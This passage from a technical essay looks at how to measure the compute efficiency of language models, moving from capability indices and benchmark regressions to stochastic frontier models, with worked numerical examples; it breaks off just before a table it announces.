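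The index's noise term for each benchmark covers more than the noise v. Epoch sets the standard deviation of a score at 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the standard deviation at a score of 50%. It starts by assuming that σ is about 0.1, or 10 points, for a typical benchmark, and the estimate can then change with the data. The random choice of questions alone would produce an error that large on a test of only 25 questions. On much longer tests, most of the scatter that Epoch allows for must therefore come from elsewhere, such as models that specialise or differences in harness. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores from outside sources generally do not use the same harness for every model.

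The statistical model treats all of this scatter as equally likely to raise or lower a score, and it has no inefficiency term u. If a poor harness holds a model back on every benchmark, the index's estimate of its capability falls, while inflated scores raise the estimate. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may report only their better results. It runs its own tests partly to limit the effect of selective reporting.

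Index values also cannot serve as output in a Farrell-style ratio, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-4.5's index value of 137.6 is 92% of GPT-5's 150. Ho and colleagues use the same kind of model but put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On their scale the two models score 2.09 and 2.65, a ratio of 79%. Log-odds have the same limitation, so an analyst can use differences on these scales but not ratios.

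Differences between index values also depend on assumptions. Epoch considers a 10-point gain equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The objection matters more for claims that progress has sped up or slowed down over several years than for comparisons of two models with similar index values.

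### One output or several

An index with one number per model assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension, and the data mostly support this. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component weights all the main benchmarks positively and accounts for about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at using tools and computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

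Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on newer models. The data come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model in the same harness, and cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks as of July 2026. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as producing professional documents or customer service. Zhu ran a factor analysis on the 96 configurations with all twelve scores. This method looks for hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. With three factors extracted, the first accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The standard rule for deciding how many factors to keep, a comparison with random data, retains only one.

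Release date explains about half of the variation in that first factor (R² of 0.505). After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Newer models have more compute, better data and better methods all at once, so a general factor could reflect either a single ability or developers working on many abilities at the same time. Epoch also leaves this open, although it considers the Claude pattern slight evidence that developers have to invest in each ability separately.

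Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small, but its interval excludes zero with the linear methods that predicted best. With decision-tree methods, the plain average predicted better than the three factors. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-work benchmarks, so the gain is not evidence that paid work needs a separate ability.

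One number is therefore enough for a rough ranking, but not for measuring the inefficiency of a single model on a single benchmark. Zhu's average missed a configuration's score on a hidden work benchmark by about half a standard deviation, and an error of that size could be mistaken for efficient or inefficient use of resources. Ho and colleagues found similar deviations among developers. Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An analyst who used only GeoBench would rate Anthropic as inefficient, although the company had probably put its effort elsewhere. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

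### Training compute that nobody has published

Errors in the inputs are harder to see, because compute figures rarely come with an uncertainty interval. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Developers of open models often publish both numbers. For 16 models, mostly large commercial ones, the researchers use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe these estimates as subject to substantial uncertainty.

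Such an estimate can be far off, as in the case of GPT-4.5. The study puts its training compute at 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶, an eighth of the study's figure. An Epoch researcher told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that even a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, twice the most that Epoch estimates OpenAI used.

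Epoch AI's database marks many of its figures as low-precision or speculative. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch imputed the compute from benchmark scores. Regressing scores on these imputed values would be circular, because a model that scores well gets a high compute estimate, which makes its score look normal for its compute and hides any unusual efficiency.

Training compute also leaves out much of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final training run, but notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 is 12 index points ahead of GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run, so it looks far more efficient, but part of that advantage came from compute that x doesn't include. Training compute also excludes the large amount of compute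 that reasoning models use while answering. Mertens and colleagues left ten of these models out of their sample because they had no data on that compute.

### Prices and borrowed capability

Prices are easier to find than compute figures, but they include a margin. Suppose model A costs its developer $4 per million tokens and sells for $10, while model B costs $5 and sells for $6. B's price is 40% lower, although it costs 25% more to run. A price ratio is the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of the markups, so unless the analyst knows the costs, a difference in markup will be counted as a difference in efficiency.

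Distillation distorts the comparison more than a margin does, and it is harder to detect. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student inherits some of the teacher's ability, but its recorded compute covers only its own training run. Suppose a student trained on 10²³ operations scores as well as an ordinary model trained on 10²⁴. The student looks ten times as efficient, even if the teacher needed 10²⁶. If the developer would have trained the teacher anyway, the student does require little extra compute, but a developer without a teacher could not match it by copying the student's training method.

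Mertens and colleagues look for the model trained with the least compute that reaches 15% on MMLU-Pro, their measure of output. Among major developers, this minimum fell fiftyfold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller network to imitate the larger one, its teacher. For a 4-billion-parameter model, 10^21.4 operations correspond to about 100 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use to train such a model from scratch. The count leaves out the teacher's training, so the fiftyfold fall overstates the drop in compute needed to reach 15%. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the ingredients of a developer's "secret sauce".

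### The regression

Mertens and colleagues fit one equation to 809 models, most of them from the Open LLM Leaderboard:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

Here p is the MMLU-Pro score corrected for guessing. The period term takes one of three values, depending on when the model came out between late 2022 and early 2025. The developer term covers ten major developers and three groups of smaller ones, with the smallest as the baseline. The researchers call the residual "model technical efficiency".

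For GPT-4.5, compute contributes 0.789 × 27.6, or 21.78, the constant is −21.10, the period adds 0.69 and OpenAI's developer term adds 0.81. These sum to 2.17 in log-odds, a predicted score of 90%. The actual score was 84.6%, or 1.70 in log-odds, so the residual is −0.47.

The researchers use a Shapley decomposition to work out how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Compute, period and developer overlap, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which an analyst adds them. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone explains 25% and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40% if it is entered first and 25% if it is entered second, so its Shapley share is the average, 32.5%.

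In the full sample, compute has a share of 32% and the residual 47%. Developers account for most of the remaining fifth and shared progress over time for very little. The slope differs between subsamples, and the standard errors are in brackets:

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Unexplained | 1.27 log-odds as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 (0.19) | 47% | 41 |
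| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 (0.14) | 36% | 27 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 (0.24) | 32% | 14 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 (0.12) | 39% | 530 |

### From log-odds to compute factors

The last column of the table converts a gap in log-odds into the amount of extra compute that would produce the same gap. If ten times the compute adds 0.79, then M times the compute adds 0.79 × log₁₀(M). Setting this equal to the gap and solving for M gives:

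M = 10^(gap/slope)

The rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 log-odds, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.20/0.79), or 1.8. The rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 log-odds, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 9.

Every compute factor in the study comes from this formula. Models from the last period score 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first at the same compute and with the same developer, which the formula converts to the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Models from the middle period score 0.70 higher than those from the first, so there is no estimated shared progress between the middle and last periods. Among the major developers alone, the gain is only 2.2-fold and is not statistically significant.

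Compared with small developers, the developer factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft's small Phi models trained partly on text written by larger models, so its factor may include the same kind of borrowed compute as Minitron's. OpenAI's factor is about 10 and Anthropic's is about 9, but the regression terms behind them have standard errors nearly as large as the terms themselves. These estimates are therefore too uncertain to show that either company uses compute better than a small developer does.

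The 41-fold compute gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the residual is less well established than the underlying gap of 1.27 log-odds, because it is very sensitive to the slope used to convert log-odds into compute. The same 1.27 log-odds would be a factor of 14 with the slope for smaller models and 530 with the slope for larger ones. The full-sample slope has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17, which alone would put the factor between about 12 and 1,200.

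### Is the residual efficiency?

The choice of questions adds almost no noise to the residual. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 0.02 log-odds, equivalent to a difference of about 5% in compute. If all models were equally efficient, this error would produce a gap of only about 15% in compute between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Wrong compute figures could explain far more. If the recorded compute were typically off by a factor of about four, those errors alone would produce a 41-fold gap. Errors that large are unlikely for open models with published token counts but plausible for commercial ones. GPT-4.5's residual of −0.47 means that it used its compute about a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI's other models did on average. If its true compute was a tenth of the recorded figure and the rest of the regression stayed the same, its predicted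 score would fall to 80%. GPT-4.5 would then beat the prediction and be about 2.5 times as efficient as the average, rather than a quarter as efficient.

Errors in compute also flatten the slope, which inflates every compute factor. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. With that spread, random errors that are typically a factor of two would lower the slope by about a tenth. Correcting for this would raise the slope from 0.79 to 0.88 and reduce the 41-fold gap to about 28-fold, even before subtracting the part of the residual that the errors cause.

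Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, on 793 models, and found that compute remained the main source of progress at the top. That check supports their broad conclusion but weakens one claim. With GPT-4.5 as the final top scorer, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in the best score since Llama 2 70B (2.9 log-odds against an actual 2.5). Without the estimated models, the final top scorer is DeepSeek-V3, and compute accounts for 1.5 log-odds of a rise from 30.2% to 73.2%, which is 1.8. (The study's table gives this rise as 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 version.)

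Fine-tuning, specialisation and contamination also contribute. The study found token counts for 211 base models and applied them to 770 models on the leaderboard. Two models fine-tuned from the same base therefore have the same compute, and any difference between their scores goes to the developer term or the residual. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on the other test. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. If the residual measured how well a model generally used its compute, the two gaps should be more similar. Contamination can also look like efficiency. If memorised answers raise a score from 50% to 55%, the formula converts the gain to 1.8 times the compute.

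Efficiency probably explains some of the gap. Better data and training methods produce stronger models from the same compute, and the researchers' explanation that developers experiment and get uneven results is reasonable. But the regression can't separate efficiency from the other causes, so "technical efficiency" is one possible reading of the residual. If the slope is right, 41 is closer to an upper limit on the spread in efficiency than to an estimate of it.

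Least squares fits an average performance line through the middle of the data, so the residuals sum to zero and about half the models lie above the line. Measuring inefficiency, u, from this line would give those models negative values, but u cannot be negative. A best-practice frontier would lie higher, and nearly every model would fall below it, including many that are above the average line.

The developer terms include part of that shortfall. If a company wastes compute in the same way on every model, the waste is counted in its developer term and not in the residual. An average DeepSeek model has a residual near zero, although Microsoft's developer factor is about 26 times as large as DeepSeek's. The 41-fold gap is therefore between models measured against their own developer's average. To measure distance from best practice, a frontier analysis would also have to include the differences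 between developers.

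## The composed-error model

Least squares fits a line through the middle of the data, so an analyst who wants a frontier has to raise it. Economists at first raised it until no observation lay above it. In 1968 Dennis Aigner and S. F. Chu chose, from the lines that met this condition, the one with the smallest total shortfall. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, objected that outliers have an extreme effect on such a line. In benchmark data, one model's lucky score would set the line's height, as the 73% score did for the envelope in the earlier example.

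Aigner and colleagues instead let the frontier itself vary with chance. Their example is a farmer who loses a crop to drought. Against a fixed frontier he looks inefficient, but against a frontier that falls in a bad year he is only unlucky. Meeusen and van den Broeck (1977), in *Efficiency Estimation from Cobb-Douglas Production Functions with Composed Error*, arrived at the same idea independently. For language models, with training compute as the input, the equation would be:

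ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(compute) + v − u

The first two terms on the right are the frontier f(x). The rest is the composed error, v − u, which economists write as ε.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a stochastic frontier fitted to language models' benchmark scores. Erol and colleagues cite the 1977 paper, but their cost frontier has no noise term. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022) fits an envelope instead. The worked numbers in this section therefore use invented scales for noise and inefficiency, and a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute from the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

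### The parameters

Noise, v, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σv. Inefficiency, u, follows a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero. Small values of u are therefore the most common, and larger values are steadily rarer. Both u and v must also be independent of each other and of compute.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
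|---|---|---|
| β₀ | height of the frontier | 0.32 above the least-squares constant |
| β₁ | log-odds gained from ten times the compute | 0.79 |
| σv | scale of the noise | 0.3 |
| σu | scale of the inefficiency | 0.4 |
| σ = √(σv² + σu²) | combined scale | 0.5 |
| λ = σu/σv | inefficiency relative to noise | 1.33 |
| γ = σu²/σ² | the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.64 |

The half-normal inefficiency term u has a mean of σu√(2/π), or 0.32 here, so models fall 0.32 log-odds short of best practice on average. This is like having 2.5 times less compute. The variance of u is (1 − 2/π)σu², or 0.058, because σu is the standard deviation of the normal distribution before taking absolute values. The variance of v is 0.09, so inefficiency accounts for 39% of the total variance of 0.148. γ is higher, at 0.64, because it uses σu² instead of the variance of u.

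Under these assumptions, least squares estimates the slope β₁ correctly but underestimates the constant by the average of u, because u lowers scores by the same average amount at every level of compute. The estimated slope would be wrong if inefficiency depended on compute, for instance if developers wasted less on their most expensive runs.

The fitted v includes more than the variation between repeated measurements. The equation separates deviations by the shape of their distribution, so v includes anything that raises scores as often as it lowers them. On MMLU-Pro, the random choice of questions adds almost nothing to v, so a σv of 0.3 would have to come mostly from other sources, such as compute figures that are typically off by a factor of 2.4.

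### The density and the likelihood

Many pairs of u and v produce the same ε. A deviation of −0.5, for example, could be u = 0.5 with v = 0, or u = 0.7 with v = 0.2. The density of ε adds up the probabilities of all these combinations:

f(ε) = ∫ f_u(u) f_v(ε + u) du, for u from 0 to infinity

For a normal v and a half-normal u, the integral comes out as:

f(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−ελ/σ)

φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The factor φ(ε/σ) is a bell curve centred on zero, and Φ(−ελ/σ) skews it to the left, more strongly for larger λ. In the example, the density is 4 × 0.242 × 0.909 = 0.88 at ε = −0.5 and 4 × 0.242 × 0.091 = 0.09 at ε = +0.5, so a model is ten times as likely to be near −0.5 as near +0.5. About a fifth of models lie above the frontier f(x), because their luck exceeds their inefficiency.

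If λ is zero, Φ equals one half everywhere, so the density is normal and the equation is an ordinary regression. As λ grows without limit, the density above zero vanishes, no model can exceed the frontier, and the equation becomes the kind of frontier that Aigner and Chu fitted in 1968.

To estimate the parameters, an analyst looks for the values under which the observed scores are most probable. The density of a whole sample is the product of the densities of its members, and its logarithm is a sum:

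ln L = Σ [ln 2 − ln σ + ln φ(εᵢ/σ) + ln Φ(−εᵢλ/σ)]

Each εᵢ is a model's log-odds score minus the frontier at its compute, so it changes whenever β₀ or β₁ changes. Suppose three models with the same compute score 38%, 50% and 62%, or −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in log-odds. With the scales fixed at their example values, the log-likelihood depends on the height of the frontier.

| Height of the frontier (log-odds) | ε of the three models | Log-likelihood |
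|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.5, 0.0, +0.5 | −2.78 |
| 0.4 | −0.9, −0.4, +0.1 | −1.65 |
| 0.5 | −1.0, −0.5, 0.0 | −1.89 |
| 0.8 | −1.3, −0.8, −0.3 | −3.69 |

The maximum is at a height of about 0.33. A line through the middle of the three scores fits badly because it makes deviations of +0.5 and −0.5 equally common. A frontier that touches the best model, at 0.5, fits better but assumes that luck did not affect the best score. In practice, software varies β₀, β₁, σ and λ together until no change improves the total.

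### What identifies the split

The shape of the deviations' distribution can be used to separate v from u, but their total variance cannot, since a variance of 0.148 could come entirely from noise. Noise is symmetric, and inefficiency only lowers scores, so the composed error has a longer tail on the left. Skewness measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean (the third central moment) divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution.

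The third central moment of u follows from its first three averages. For a half-normal variable these are E(u) = σu√(2/π), E(u²) = σu² and E(u³) = 2σu³√(2/π). Therefore:

E[(u − E(u))³] = E(u³) − 3E(u)E(u²) + 2E(u)³ = σu³ √(2/π) (4/π − 1) ≈ 0.218σu³

Because v and u are independent, the third central moment of ε is the sum of the third central moments of v and −u. The first is zero, so the third central moment of ε is −0.218σu³, or −0.0140 when σu = 0.4. The standard deviation of ε is √0.148, or 0.385, and its cube is 0.0570, so the skewness is −0.0140/0.0570, or about −0.25.

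An analyst can reverse the calculation. A third moment of −0.0140 gives σu³ = 0.064 and σu = 0.4. Subtracting the variance of u, 0.058, from the total variance leaves 0.09 for the noise, so σv = 0.3. Aigner and colleagues mention this method as an alternative to maximum likelihood, which uses the whole shape of the distribution.

The calculation is fragile because the third moment depends on the cube of σu. Halving σu from 0.4 to 0.2 with the same noise reduces the third moment to an eighth and brings the skewness to about −0.05, so moderate inefficiency barely skews the residuals.

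The sample skewness also has a sampling error, typically about √(6/n) for n models. With 50 models that is 0.35, which is larger in magnitude than the true skewness of −0.25. If the sample skewness is too low by 0.35, the backward calculation gives σu = 0.54 and an average inefficiency of 0.43 log-odds. If it is too high by 0.35, it becomes positive and the calculation gives no inefficiency. With 809 models, errors of the typical size give an average inefficiency between 0.28 and 0.35, compared with a true value of 0.32.

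*Frontier and Efficiency Analysis* shows the effect in a fairly large simulated sample of 400 firms, with σv = 0.20 and σu = 0.45. The theoretical skewness for these values is −0.52, but the least-squares residuals have a skewness of only −0.24. Maximum likelihood then estimates σv at 0.24 and σu at 0.39, so it counts part of the inefficiency as noise.

Aigner and colleagues concluded from their own simulations that λ and the intercept are hard to estimate even with 100 observations. In one set, they drew 100 samples of 100 observations each with a true λ of 1.24, close to the 1.33 of the example here. The estimates averaged 1.57, and their root mean squared error was 1.24, as large as λ itself. When the true λ was 0.83, the average estimate was about half that. Coelli (1995), in *Estimators and hypothesis tests for a stochastic frontier function*, also found substantial bias when inefficiency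 makes up a small part of the composed error.

### Residuals with the wrong sign

With few models, the sample skewness can easily be positive even though the true skewness is negative, which econometricians call the wrong-skewness problem. The table gives its probability for the example scales, using the √(6/n) approximation. The sample sizes of 61, 122 and 809 match those in the regressions by Mertens and colleagues.

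| Models in the sample | Typical error of the skewness | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 61 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 122 | 0.22 | 13% |
| 809 | 0.09 | 0.2% |

Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, measured these probabilities by drawing 1,000 samples for each combination of λ and sample size. When inefficiency and noise had equal scales (λ = 1), almost a third of the samples of 100 observations had the wrong sign, as did about 3.5% of the samples of 1,000. When λ² was 0.5, about 22.5% of the samples of 1,000 had the wrong sign. When λ² was 0.1, the chance of a wrong sign was still 20% with 100,000 observations.

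Donald Waldman proved in 1982 that the maximum likelihood estimate of σu in such a sample is exactly zero and the estimated slope is the least-squares slope. The frontier coincides with the average line, all the scatter counts as noise, and every model receives an inefficiency of zero. An analyst with 50 models would report that all of them use their compute equally well, although in the example their inefficiencies have a standard deviation of 0.24 log-odds, equivalent to a factor of two in compute.

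Simar and Wilson advise against changing the equation or the sample in response to this result, as researchers often do. A correct equation produces wrongly skewed samples at a predictable rate, so discarding them biases the remaining results. They knew of no published paper that reported a σu of zero, even though such estimates should be common, which suggests that published studies overstate inefficiency on average. They recommend collecting more data instead. This is practical for the thousands of fine-tuned open models, but not for a study of the largest commercial models.

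Cai, Feng and colleagues propose adjusting the estimates so that the residuals have the expected skewness, without changing the equation. This works if the skewness has the wrong sign only because the sample is small. But the sign may also reflect the true distribution of inefficiency. Haschka (2024), in *Endogeneity in stochastic frontier models with 'wrong' skewness*, points out that if inefficiency does not have its long tail on the high side, the estimated efficiency scores converge to one. This could happen with language models. Suppose a few developers know a training method that most others lack. Most models then have a large u and a few have a small one, so the residuals have their long tail on the right. Fitting the half-normal equation would then give an estimate of no inefficiency, even though most developers are far from best practice. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model*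 (2026) lists proposals from 2012 to 2025 for handling wrong skewness, so the problem has no standard solution yet.

Inefficiency isn't the only source of asymmetry in benchmark scores. Contamination raises some scores and lengthens the right tail. In the example with 809 models, suppose a dozen had memorised enough answers to gain one log-odds each, the equivalent of a rise from 50% to 73%. This would add +0.0142 to the third moment, enough to cancel the −0.0140 from the inefficiency of all the models. Crashes lower some scores and lengthen the left tail. If a dozen models lost one log-odds each to a faulty test setup, the third moment would double and the backward calculation would raise σu from 0.4 to about 0.5. About 1.5% of the sample can determine whether the method finds a good deal of inefficiency or none, so an analyst should look at the extreme residuals individually before trusting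 the skewness.

A formal test for inefficiency uses the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the frontier and the least-squares line. Because σu cannot be negative, its estimate is zero in about half of large samples without inefficiency, and the statistic is then also zero. The 5% threshold is therefore 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. Simar and Wilson found that this kind of test performs well in simulations, while the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, performs very badly.

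### Estimating the inefficiency of one model

Even a perfect fit gives only ε for each model. Aigner and colleagues could estimate average inefficiency but not the inefficiency of a single producer. *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function Model* (Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues, 1982) introduced a method for doing so, based on which values of u are plausible given the observed ε.

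The answer comes from the same combinations that make up the density. Each value of u requires a noise of v = ε + u, and the probability of the pair is proportional to:

exp(−½[u²/σu² + (ε + u)²/σv²])

Completing the square in u turns the bracket into (u − μ*)²/σ*² + ε²/σ², where:

μ* = −εσu²/σ² and σ* = σuσv/σ

The term ε²/σ² doesn't depend on u, so for a given ε it drops out. What remains is a normal curve for u with centre μ* and standard deviation σ*, cut off at zero because u cannot be negative. Its mean is the usual estimate of inefficiency:

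E(u | ε) = μ* + σ* φ(μ*/σ*)/Φ(μ*/σ*)

A model with ε = −0.5 is 0.5 log-odds below the frontier but only 0.18 below the average line. The centre μ* is 0.5 × 0.16/0.25 = 0.32, and σ* is 0.4 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.24. Their ratio is 1.33, where φ is 0.164 and Φ is 0.909. The estimated inefficiency is 0.32 + 0.24 × 0.164/0.909, or 0.36 log-odds. At a slope of 0.79, this is equivalent to a factor of 10^(0.36/0.79), or about 2.9, in compute. With best practice, the developer would have needed only about a third of the compute.

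Between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the cut-off normal curve, u runs from 0.03 to 0.80 log-odds, equivalent to a factor of 1.1 to 10 in compute. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a model that is nearly as good as its compute allows to one that wasted nine-tenths of it.

| ε | Estimated u | 95% interval | Estimated u as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 1.4 |
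| 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.54 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.80 | 2.9 |
| −1.0 | 0.64 | 0.18 to 1.11 | 6.5 |

The estimates vary much less than the deviations do. A model 0.5 log-odds above the frontier still gets an estimated inefficiency of 0.11, since good luck may have hidden some inefficiency. For a model 1 log-odds below the frontier, the decomposition attributes about a third of the gap to bad luck. The estimate always rises as ε falls, as Jondrow and colleagues note. It therefore ranks models in the same order as their residuals, and the decomposition adds only the size of the inefficiency and the uncertainty about it.

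Jondrow and colleagues applied the method to 111 steam-electric power plants and found an average inefficiency of about 9.6%. They estimated u at 0.37 for the worst plant (interval 0.27 to 0.47) and 0.017 for the best (interval 0.0005 to 0.057). These intervals are much narrower than those in the table because the plants had little noise (σv = 0.06) and a λ of 2.1.

Adding more models to the sample cannot narrow the interval for any one model much. It improves the estimates of β₀, β₁, σv and σu, but each model still has only one ε, from which both v and u must be inferred. Jondrow and colleagues make this point, and Schmidt and Sickles (1984) repeat it in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*. Only more information about the same model, such as repeated measurements, would help.

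The interval also understates the uncertainty in small samples, because it treats the four parameters as known. For the model at 0.18 below the average line, a sample of 50 whose skewness is one sampling error too negative would give an inefficiency of 0.53 instead of 0.36, or 4.7 times the compute. An equal error in the other direction would give zero. *Inferences from Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2010) found that conventional intervals contain the true value far less often than they should when inefficiency is small relative to noise. Coverage improves only slowly with sample size. Simar and Wilson got much better results with bagging, which refits the equation on many simulated samples and combines the estimates.

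### Efficiency as a ratio of odds

Efficiency, exp(−u), is a share of the maximum output when the outcome is the logarithm of output. When the outcome is a log-odds score, exp(−u) is a ratio of odds, because subtracting u from the log-odds multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(−u). For the model with an estimated u of 0.36, exp(−u) is 0.70, so its odds of a correct answer are 70% of what they would be without inefficiency. How much this lowers the score depends on how high the score would otherwise be.

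| Observed score | Score without the inefficiency | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 59.0% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Reading 0.70 as a share of the score would imply that the model at 90% could reach 129%. The odds ratio and the score ratio approximately agree only at low scores, where the odds nearly equal the score. Using ln(p) as the outcome would give a true share, but it would also allow the frontier to exceed 100%. On the log-odds scale, reporting the compute factor or the two scores is clearer than reporting exp(−u).

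Simar and Wilson and the documentation for the PanelBox statistics package, *Stochastic Frontier Theory*, both recommend averaging exp(−u) over the plausible values of u, because applying the exponential to the average u gives a different result. For the example model, averaging gives 0.71 instead of 0.70, a negligible difference compared with the width of the interval.

### Other distributions for inefficiency

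Production theory does not imply that inefficiency is half-normal. Meeusen and van den Broeck used an exponential distribution, which has one parameter, its mean. Like the half-normal, it peaks at zero, but it has a longer tail, so it produces the same skewness with less inefficiency.

Assuming an exponential distribution for u instead of a half-normal one can change the estimates substantially. The third central moment of an exponential variable is twice the cube of its mean, so the example's third moment of −0.0140 gives u a mean of 0.19 log-odds, compared with 0.32 under the half-normal. The variance left over for noise rises from 0.09 to 0.11. The frontier is lower, and the model 0.18 below the average line has an estimated inefficiency of 0.20 (1.8 times the compute) instead of 0.36 (2.9 times). Both distributions reproduce the variance and skewness of the residuals exactly. In principle,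 one could distinguish them by finer details of the residuals' shape, but that takes a large sample.

The manual for *frontier*, a command in the statistics program Stata, shows the same pattern in real data on the manufacture of transport equipment in 25 US states. The average estimated inefficiency is 0.18 with a half-normal u and 0.14 with an exponential one. The order of the states barely changes. Florida is the least efficient in both versions, with estimated inefficiencies of 0.52 and 0.59, and only a few states ranked close together swap places. The inefficiency is not statistically significant in either version (p = 0.256 and 0.135), which the manual attributes partly to the small sample. Aigner and colleagues found even weaker evidence of inefficiency in US primary metals and US agriculture, where it accounted for about half a percent or less of the variance. However, they had only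 state averages, which may hide differences between individual plants and farms.

Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, prefers the exponential distribution because it may separate the two error terms better than the half-normal and especially the truncated-normal. He also found that software sometimes has trouble estimating σv and σu directly, so he has it search for the total variance and γ instead. This makes the search more stable but adds no information to the data.

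The truncated-normal distribution has an additional parameter, μ, the centre of the normal curve before it is cut off at zero. When μ = 0, it is the half-normal distribution. When μ is positive, the most common level of inefficiency is above zero, which may describe an industry in which few developers are near best practice. But the residuals contain the least information in this case. For example, if every developer loses about one log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, u is almost perfectly symmetric, so the residuals have no noticeable skew. A half-normal fit would then put average inefficiency near zero, even though the average model does no better than a best-practice model with an eighteenth of its compute.

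## Repeated runs and other data that sharpen the composed-error model

An AI evaluator can give the same model the same test several times. The spread between runs directly measures part of the noise, and an analyst can enter it in the composed-error model as a known number. Economists who study farms often have to infer the noise from skewness because they can't rerun a harvest with different weather.

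### Measured noise in the likelihood

Suppose an evaluator runs model i on a benchmark Kᵢ times, and the log-odds scores have a standard deviation of sᵢ. The average of the runs then has a noise variance of sᵢ²/Kᵢ. The likelihood keeps the form it had in the previous section, except that each model now has its own scales:

σᵢ² = σu² + sᵢ²/Kᵢ and λᵢ = σu√Kᵢ/sᵢ

Only the frontier and σu remain to be estimated, and σu can now be estimated from the total variance of the residuals instead of their skewness. In the running example, subtracting the noise variance of 0.09 from the total variance of 0.148 leaves 0.058 for inefficiency, which gives σu = 0.4. A variance is much easier to estimate than a third moment. The true average inefficiency in the example is 0.32 log-odds. With 50 models, a typical sampling error in the variance would give an estimate between 0.22 and 0.39, while the same calculation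 from skewness gave a range from zero to 0.43. The chance of estimating no inefficiency falls from 24% to about 2%.

Reruns also narrow the interval for a single model, which a larger sample of models cannot do. Averaging nine independent runs divides the standard deviation of the noise between runs by three, so σv in the example would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 if all the noise came from that source. The table applies the single-model estimator from the previous section to the same residual of −0.5 in each case.

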